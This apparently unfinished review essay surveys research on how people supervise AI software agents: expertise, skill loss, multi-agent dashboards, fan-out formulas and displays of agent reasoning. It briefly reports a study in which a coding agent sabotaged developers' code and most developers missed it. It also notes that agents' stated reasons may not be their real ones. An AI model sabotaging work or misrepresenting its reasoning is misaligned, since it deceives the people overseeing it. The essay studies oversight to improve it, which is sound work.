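A licensed reactor crew learns one plant and can rehearse its known failures in a simulator until the crew knows when to take over. Operators often get less preparation than this. Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' training, and most participants in the operator experiments had no expertise in the work. It is therefore fairer to compare people who use software agents with the briefly trained students in those experiments. The students still had an advantage, because they prepared for one specific program and received feedback on their decisions.

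Users learn about software agents mainly by using them. Of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, one was unsure how the agents reasoned, one had never explored the settings, and one used an agent that another team had configured. Over time, some developed a sense of what an agent gets wrong, though a new model version can make that sense out of date.

Experience with agents may help less than one would expect. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill seems to have mattered more. Participants who had used agents more were no better at fixing hidden defects, but better programmers were. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

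Feedback may have helped too. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how well their first three solutions had actually worked. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. Practice could explain some of this increase, since everyone got the feedback and there was no comparison group. Users seldom get such feedback outside a laboratory, because unnoticed defects go unreported.

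Ma and colleagues show what happens when the supervisor doesn't know the task. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same agent and 30 minutes to complete a data-science assignment that the company had used in hiring. The participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left, as the brief stated. The agent's usual solution was to invent the missing information from other columns and then predict it from those same columns. For example, it might count people as leavers if their emails had dropped off, and then find that a drop in emails predicts leaving. Such a model appears over 90 per cent accurate, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts real departures.

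Fifteen participants produced a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who built them noticed it. The novices' work was somewhat more complete than the experts', but the novices scored 22 per cent on questions about what they had built, while the experts scored 51 per cent. One novice, a designer, submitted a complete solution after sending the agent two prompts but could not explain how the model worked. Another kept reading the agent's output but admitted being unable to spot any problems in it.

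Expertise did not guarantee a good result. Four of the 11 people with flawed models were experts, and three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding because they had left nearly everything to the agent. The sample was small, the participants rated their own expertise, and half an hour left little time for checking. More time could let experts go back and do the checking they skipped, but it would not solve the novices' problem, because they delegated when they did not know enough to steer the agent.

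Checking an agent's work can require knowledge of the field even when its answer is correct. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that tested agents on recordings of fruit flies. An agent had to compare the flies' speeds with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across flies. Instead, it used the data from one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the final figures passed the laboratory's check. The scientists rejected the result only after they looked at how the agent had reached it, because they knew that the method requires data from every fly.

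A person without technical training can still supervise a good deal of software agents' work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. She could not judge the code, so she concentrated on the decisions with lasting consequences. She tried each change in a private copy of the system, and nothing went live without her approval. The agents had no access to live data.

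This worked better for features she could try out than for things she could not see, such as whether a backup was usable. For those she relied on automatic monitors and reviewing agents, some of which failed silently. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm, and one report left checks that had returned no result out of its pass rate. Another monitor misclassified long-running work as a fault and disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair it. She learned not to trust a test until she had deliberately caused the failure it was supposed to catch and seen the test respond. This is one person's project, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform is secure. But her checks required no programming knowledge, only the habit of asking what a reassuring result had measured.

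### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

People may also lose their knowledge of the task as they use the agent. Mitchell and colleagues, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people's skills up, and leaves them the rare, difficult cases that need those skills most. People who only watch also lose track of the situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, so they are poorly placed to take over suddenly.

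Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to language models. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, and a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. Training on such approvals would favour agents whose plans are easy to skim rather than easy to check.

The evidence is strongest for a loss of understanding of the work at hand. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The students who used the agent finished faster and more accurately, but then scored far lower on questions about their own code, although they had been able to inspect every change. When all the students had to extend their games without the agent, those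 who had used it did little better than the others. Stronger students understood their code better in both groups, but among those who had used the agent, the stronger students could not be identified from the first version of their games.

There is less evidence that people fail to acquire skills. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later comprehension test, with the steepest decline among those who delegated everything. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. The amount of reasoning they had done themselves explained this better than how often they had asked for help.

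It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. Among developers, 12 of the 21 experienced users in a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026) worried about losing their own understanding of their code.

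Mitchell and colleagues' phrase goes beyond what these studies show. The studies measured what happens when people hand work over, but none followed supervisors for months to see whether they caught fewer errors. Among Ma's participants, those who stayed more involved understood their work much better (a rank correlation of 0.73). Close supervision may therefore protect a person's understanding, and the harm may come from delegating without it. But for Balepur's students, the chance to review each change did not make up for not writing the code. The evidence for a decline is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, since Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on Dhanorkar's interviews, and Samir Passi co-wrote both papers and *The Oversight Fallacy*.

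### Remedies and objections

Some of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies slow the user down at important moments, such as having the software ask people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Others save attention by grouping related actions into one review and leaving routine checks to software. Organisations could also schedule breaks, have people do the task regularly without AI, and plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them.

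Dissanayake's results are relevant to two of the proposals. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that a planted error might sharpen attention only briefly. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, which they acknowledge is a form of workplace surveillance. In Dissanayake's study, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into repairing it.

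They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should approve it, which a company can arrange but a person working alone can't. Passi and Singh likewise divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and choose what to show according to the user and the task. Deployers should give supervisors time, training, relevant expertise and the authority to stop an agent. Someone like the shop owner with the customer database is both deployer and supervisor, and has no one to provide these things.

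The remedies also reduce the output that people use agents for. In Ma's study, the participants with the better understanding finished about 30 per cent of the assignment on average, compared with 76 per cent for the others. With a deadline half an hour away, many people would choose the more complete assignment over the better understanding.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They also cite users' own reports of mental decline, and brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither kind of evidence measures how well people supervise agents. *Faster AI, Uneven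 Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies largely points against lasting skill loss. The improvement in Dissanayake's second round also suggests that people can adapt, at least when someone shows them their mistakes.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, better tools and more transparency are necessary but will not solve the problem on their own. An explanation is useful only to someone with the attention and skill to examine it, and it can increase trust that the agent has not earned. The novice who read on without understanding is an example.

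The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such agents to be achievable, and that training on the approval of inattentive users would not produce them. Passi and Singh add that more reliable agents fail less often, but that their failures are harder to notice because users stop expecting them. Neither reply settles how much checking a rare failure justifies, which depends largely on what the agent can damage.

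## Can a status display keep a person informed about several software agents?

Developers often start another agent while waiting for one to finish a long task. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at the research organisation where they worked. Eight usually ran three coding sessions at once, and one handed small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. Nobody can read everything that many agents write. According to measurements cited in the paper, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. Someone with several agents therefore has to rely mostly on Level 1 information, the agent's current state and plan, presented briefly enough to take in at a glance.

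### What the action log can fill in

Drone operators have long had displays of this kind. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used a simulator in which one person supervises four drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. A status window listed each drone's target, current action, position, course and weapons. The drones on the map changed colour to show what they were doing, and their messages appeared in a separate window from messages from people.

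Most of these items have a counterpart for a software agent, and the surrounding software can fill in many of them from the action log.

| Drone display | Software agent | Can the action log supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current action, such as flying to a target or circling | Running, waiting for a person, or blocked | Partly. Questions and errors leave an entry, but a long silence may mean slow work or a hang |
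| Position | Last action and its time | Yes |
| Areas entered | Files and accounts touched | Mostly. A script can change files that the command does not name |
| Fuel used | Time and money spent | Time, yes. Money, if the log includes token counts |
| Time of arrival | Progress | Usually not |

The fuel row is an imperfect comparison because a drone's tank has a known size, so the operator can see how much fuel is left, while a display can show how much an agent has left to spend only if somebody has set a budget.

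*Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of tools for running agents, includes sample log entries for a refund request to show what such tools collect. Each entry has a time to the millisecond, the name of an agent and a label for the event. One entry records that an agent checked the refund policy and found the customer eligible for a refund of 1,299 because of a defective product. The entry is good evidence that the check took place and of what it returned, but not that the product was defective.

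Current dashboards display much the same fields. *AgentGUI* (2026) shows all of a person's agent sessions on one screen, with their files, elapsed time and recent actions. *MyAG* (2026) adds charts of token and time use, and *Project Progress Desk* (2026) summarizes the status of a person's Claude Code and Codex projects.

A reader also needs to know how old each field is. The sample dashboard in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) shows the age of each agent's last heartbeat, a regular signal that the agent is still running. If an agent becomes unreachable, its last known task stays on the screen, marked as stale. Without the mark, an agent that crashed an hour ago would appear to be still working.

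Progress is the hardest field to supply. A drone's route has a fixed length, so software can divide the distance flown by the total. A software agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows how many there will be. An agent that has run 40 commands may be one command from finishing, or it may be using an approach that won't work. The display can show a progress figure when the task has a fixed size. The shop owner's agent could show that it has compared 9,000 of the 12,400 customer records, but an agent looking for the cause of a crash has no such total.

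In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to have a language model predict how long a run would take from the prompt and the first signs of activity. The predictions were not accurate enough, tended to be too long, and varied with the model and platform, so the researchers used elapsed time instead. The people they interviewed could not predict run times either; one said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

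A dashboard can still count whole tasks. Long and colleagues' tool sorts them into Done, Running Now and Next. When an agent reports that a task is finished, the tool asks the developer to inspect the result and confirm it, which separates the agent's report from the developer's acceptance.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave the quantity its name, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, set out the version used here:

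fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore the robot's best performance. For software agents, these are roughly the unattended running time and the handling time.

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes before it finishes or needs an answer, and the developer then takes 8 minutes to review the work and write the next instruction. While that agent runs, the developer has time to deal with 2.5 others (20 divided by 8), for a total of 3.5 agents. In practice the limit is three, because each agent's cycle lasts 28 minutes. Three agents take up 24 minutes of the developer's time per cycle, and a fourth would raise that to 32.

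Even three agents is an optimistic estimate, because the formula assumes a person who never pauses and always turns to the right agent at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three agents would keep the developer busy for 86 per cent of the cycle, and two for 57 per cent.

Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the formula by adding two kinds of waiting to the interaction time. If two drones need help at once, one has to wait its turn. A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They treated the time an operator needs to get back into a problem as already part of the interaction time, although they could not measure it separately.

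If the developer in the example needs two extra minutes to remember what each agent was doing, handling takes 10 minutes and fan-out falls to 3. If each agent also spends an average of three minutes in the queue and seven minutes stopped without the developer noticing, the divisor becomes 20 and fan-out falls to 2.

Unnoticed problems caused the longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Twelve people, most of them in the military or in officer training, each supervised four simulated drones using one of four versions of the display. On average, handling took 82 seconds and waiting in a queue took 35, but drones waited 264 seconds because of problems the operator had not noticed. Including all waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version,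 in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. If software agents are similar, a status display could help most by making it obvious that an agent has stopped.

Other measurements differ widely. In *Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue robot had a fan-out of 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without it. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), fan-out for Olsen and Wood's simulated robots leveled off at about eight, a limit Olsen and Wood suspected depended heavily on the task.

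The formula fits software agents imperfectly. A neglected agent that is waiting for an answer wastes time but seldom does damage, whereas one that has misunderstood its task keeps working while its status remains "running". Handling time may also grow with running time. If the agent in the example works for 40 minutes and leaves twice as much code to review, handling takes 16 minutes and fan-out is still 3.5. One person therefore cannot necessarily supervise more agents when each can work longer on its own.

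Crandall and colleagues also assume that the robots are independent, whereas two coding agents may edit the same file. Software users usually don't have anyone to share the queue with, either. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA paper, considers teams in which several remote pilots manage a larger number of aircraft together, so a free pilot could take an aircraft that a busy colleague can't attend to. A developer working alone with three agents has to leave two of them waiting while dealing with the third.

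### Agents of different kinds

The simple form of fan-out assumes identical machines. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot can run unattended long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If a coding agent needs eight minutes of review and a browsing agent has a question every five minutes, the browsing agent will have to wait during the review.

Monitoring different kinds of automation can also increase mental workload. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students worked with two kinds of automation: one recommended vehicles for missions, and the other kept a ship on its path. The total number of tasks stayed the same. When students monitored two systems at once instead of one at a time, their workload ratings rose from 39.8 to 48.3, and their ratings of their own situation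 awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6. They also reported being further out of the loop.

Monitoring two different systems rather than two of the same kind raised students' workload slightly, from an average of 42.7 to 45.4. It reduced their situation awareness only when they monitored both at the same time. In *From One to Many* (2024), robot operators similarly reported that the task felt harder with more active robots, especially in longer sessions.

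All of these are ratings rather than tests of what people knew. But Xu and colleagues also measured accuracy in a second experiment with 22 students. With a display limited to Level 1, the students were right about 75 per cent of the time. When the systems also showed their calculations or a diagnosis, accuracy rose to 82 per cent and workload fell. The fuller display did some of the arithmetic that the Level 1 display left to the students, so the gain may have come as much from saving them work as from explaining anything.

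### ParallelPilot

Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed arranged their screens to show every session at a glance, and some watched for the moving symbol in a terminal tab to stop. The events that most often needed their attention were finished tasks, questions, errors and unexpected delays. The developers still missed some of these, most often questions and errors.

ParallelPilot, the tool that Long and colleagues built in response, runs beside a developer's usual coding tools. Its planning screen looks for tasks that would change the same file or depend on one another, and proposes an order for them. A logger saves what each agent does, and a small language model summarizes it. The dashboard has a card for each task with its status, the files touched and a one-line summary of recent activity. If an agent asks a question, its card blinks yellow and shows the question.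 The card turns green when the agent reports it has finished. One click takes the developer to the terminal to deal with the agent directly.

In August 2026, 16 developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot. Nearly all were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tasks on a small web application with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six tasks on another application with only the GitHub Copilot coding assistant. Half used ParallelPilot first. The table shows the averages, with ratings from 1 to 7.

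| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
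| Trust in the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The differences in the last three rows were not statistically reliable. For checking the agents' output, nine participants saw no difference, four preferred ParallelPilot and three preferred working without it. ParallelPilot made it much clearer to participants when an agent needed them, but did not help them know what to do about it.

Their interviews suggest a reason. Without the tool, participants had to work out what each agent was doing every time they returned to it. This was tiring but kept the work fresh in their minds. The dashboard made it unnecessary, and one participant described the result as "giving up my internal representation". Another tended to keep moving through the plan and was less likely to inspect an agent's work closely.

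A 63 per cent rise in tasks per minute does not mean 63 per cent more good code, because the researchers checked only lightly that completed tasks were present and participants did not have to review the code. The nuclear crews who watched an automated start-up with additional displays detected fewer deviations in the plant, and ParallelPilot could have had a similar drawback that this experiment would not have revealed. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the dashboard from those of the planning screen. A better division of the work might explain much of the gain in speed, though the dashboard is more likely to explain why participants noticed sooner when agents stopped.

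### Waits too short for another task

Some waits are too short to start anything else. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but mostly found the trace unreadable. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Someone who leaves a running agent has to keep track of both the agent and the other task, because the agent may finish or get stuck at any time. One participant in a later experiment said, "your vigilance is everywhere".

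The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own window. A second language model reads the run as it happens and lists decisions the agent made without being asked, along with ideas worth exploring. For example, it might point out the formula an agent chose to calculate how many dishes a party needs. The user can ask the panel questions or draft the next instruction there, but the panel cannot change the agent's work.

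Sixteen people each completed one task with Sidecar and one without, either making short videos or building a small web tool. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both cases. They spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35 per cent without it. With Sidecar, they felt less scattered (a median of 3 instead of 6 on a seven-point scale) and more involved in what the agent was doing (5 instead of 3.5). Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working and they could stop it.

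Participants' ratings of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5. They welcomed the additional thinking about the task itself, but they also had to interpret the panel's suggestions and relate them to the agent's work. One said each new suggestion arrived before they had dealt with the last. Five said they were interested partly because the panel was new, so their interest may fade.

ParallelPilot showed people little about each agent, which made tracking easier but left their sense of control about the same. Sidecar showed people more about a single agent, which made them more involved but took more effort. The experiments used different tasks and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a person with several agents probably couldn't give each of them the attention that Sidecar encourages.

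### What alerts catch and what they hide

Alerts save the supervisor from having to look at everything. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* puts the agents most in need of attention at the top of a table, and ParallelPilot uses colour and blinking. Both depend on events that software can detect, such as an error, a question, a lost connection or a long silence, so neither alerts the supervisor to an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing.

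Alerts also take attention from whatever they don't mark. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension that arose in co-design work with emergency services and power-plant security staff. Strong alerts can improve short-term performance but narrow the operator's overview. For example, one version of Cummings and Mitchell's display highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule. When operators had nothing else to do, they kept trying to perfect the schedule, although fixing one conflict sometimes created another. In the busier sessions, operators using this version missed more problems than those with the most automated display, and drones queued for longer.

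A display can also show too many alerts. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) considers a dashboard for four delivery drones with eight readings each. Highlighting every critical reading among the 32 can overwhelm the supervisor, and repeated false warnings teach people to ignore later ones. The researchers instead train a program to learn when a highlight is worth the interruption. During training, the program loses points for each highlight and whenever the supervisor's picture of the drones is wrong. It loses more points if the supervisor is wrong about a failed rotor than about the distance to the target. In one simulated case, it highlighted a rotor that had started working again, then removed the highlight once the simulated supervisor had looked at it. It did not highlight a dangerous wind speed that the supervisor had already seen. It also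 failed to highlight some things it should have, and the researchers have not yet tested it with real people.

Such a program could plausibly rank a software agent's alerts too, but it would still depend on people acting on them. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect a coding agent's sabotage of their work. Even with explicit warnings, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

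## Does showing an agent's reasoning help people catch its errors?

An alert can show that an agent has stopped, but to notice that a running agent has gone wrong, a person has to look at what it did and why. The SAT model puts the agent's reasoning at Level 2, and most software agents already display something similar, usually a list of steps with a comment on each. In recent experiments with browsing agents, clearer displays of these steps and comments saved people time and made them more confident, but people missed about as many errors as before.

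### Symbols and free text

In the operator experiments, the agent's reasons came from a small, fixed set. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a display that used a time symbol to show that the agent was giving priority to speed. Mercado's planner compared both of its plans on the same few criteria, such as speed and coverage, which participants knew before they started and saw repeatedly. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a recent experiment of this type, 73 students chose between two vehicles 150 times.

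A browsing agent gives its reasons in sentences. Its criteria come from the user's request and whatever it finds while browsing, so they change with every task. There is also a lot to read. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 runs of browsing agents on everyday tasks and marked the steps a person would need to check the answer. The average run had 12 steps on five pages, but only three steps counted as evidence. The rest included page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks.

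The two kinds of display also differ in how easily a supervisor can notice what is missing. If a drone planner uses four criteria, a display with a symbol for each is complete, and a missing symbol is easy to see. An agent searching the web could have opened any number of other pages, so no display can list them all. A supervisor who reads the whole trace may still not learn that the answer was on a page the agent never visited. The agent's stated reasons may also not be its real ones, a problem the experiments below mostly do not address.

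### Errors in a step-by-step trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots of the pages it visited.

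In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers counted a task as wrong if the person and the agent together reached a wrong result. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participants and the agent got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

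The errors were small, but they changed the result. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct figure. The agent also used the prices for people who live outside Washington State. Only two participants caught this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

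Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. An estimated price looks much like a real one, so it gave them little reason to check. Others had doubts but did not act on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Some flaws didn't bother participants. One saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was probably enough. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the options, so they would still have something to check even if the agent were very reliable.

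### Flowchart, citations and specification

The next study tested three shorter summaries of a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes and arrows. The citation design was a short text about the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, rather than the order of events, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below these, it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family did not want guest passes. The researchers made all the summaries by hand, and participants could always open the full trace.

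Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used each design to judge three results, two of them wrong and one right. They could also answer that there was too little information to tell, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

| Design | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | All | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 391 s |
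| Citation | 52% | 83% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% | 525 s |

The specification did best and the flowchart worst, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong results amount to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, and each design had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also spent longer with the specification and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reading. Several participants found the list of requirements hard to connect to what the agent had done.

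Even so, participants gave a plausible reason for preferring the specification. One pointed out that only it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs made the agent seem more confident than the run justified. Participants liked the original trace least, but those asked to rank the designs by how well they would support checking put it first because it had the most detail.

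### Faster and more confident, with the same errors missed

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each result and could use the web freely.

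The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages against the ordinary spread of the results:

g = (average with the new interface − average with the old one) ÷ standard deviation × a correction for small samples

For example, when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means they took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

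| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all results | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all results (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

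The last column gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With 12 participants, these ranges are wide. Only the last one excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The new interface may have saved no time, and the data are also compatible with a large gain in accuracy.

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that participants rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new interface. Participants judged 24 wrong results with each interface and caught 13 with each. So in this sample the new interface did not help people find more errors, but it made them more confident about the 11 they missed.

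The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have helped them equally with the ordinary trace and the new interface. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

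Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different tool. HANSEL picks out the pages that an agent's answer depends on and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's filters still set and the important parts highlighted in red. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong town, the user can correct the town on the page. Fourteen people from a university each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with HANSEL for four and a list of source links for the other four. They could view the agent's step-by-step trace for all eight.

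People who reached the correct answer took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, and rated the effort at 2.9 instead of 4.4 out of 7. Overall accuracy was 82 per cent with HANSEL and 75 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically reliable. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted a correct one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right.

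HANSEL was still useful because it let people reach the same accuracy with less work. With only the links and the trace, people often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. A supervisor who uses the time saved to check more results would catch more errors overall, but the benefit could disappear if the added confidence leads that person to check less carefully. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to find out.

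### Why a sensible-looking process wins acceptance

When participants in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong answer, they most often said it was because the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done the same.

The aquarium task shows why this is a poor test. A careful person would look up the ticket prices, add them up for the family, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent that estimates the youth price goes through the same stages, so the outline of its run matches the person's own plan whether or not the price is real. A flowchart would help people notice a wrong plan but not a wrong number inside a good one. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and then missed an error elsewhere.

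Omissions are especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online participants one picture with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the cases with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. Since 16 per cent also reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the 39 per cent must have reported one without noticing the missing step.

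Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but a missing step leaves them no text to question. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. The researchers found that omissions were the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of samples.

Participants were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded certain (41 per cent with words such as "definitely", compared with 50 per cent with words such as "might"). Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors, but agreeing may have made them less likely to report errors, or finding an error may have led others to disagree. Moral judgements rarely have one right answer, so this experiment is only indirect evidence of how well people would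 catch errors when checking a price or a program.

Reading a model's reasons might at least teach people how it decides, and so help them anticipate its mistakes. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, although seeing the same question twice may account for some of that increase.

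The explanations helped people predict the model's answer to a new question when they stated a rule that covered it, but they sometimes misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. A drone planner that prefers the faster vehicle will keep preferring it, so its reasons help people predict its later choices, whereas a language model's reason for one answer may have little to do with its next answer.

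Even people who set out to check an agent's work often don't check the right thing. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the hidden defects in an agent's code. In 65 of the 71 attempts, the programmer did something beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases this was a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 cases the programmer examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced output that exposed the defect, but five programmers didn't understand what that output meant.

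In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the defect, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Choosing that test requires thinking about what the task demands, which an account of what the agent did doesn't necessarily prompt. Programmers recognised the defect in 54 per cent of cases in the second half of the experiment, up from 31 per cent in the first. They did not check more often, but they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better.

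### Is the idea at fault, or the display?

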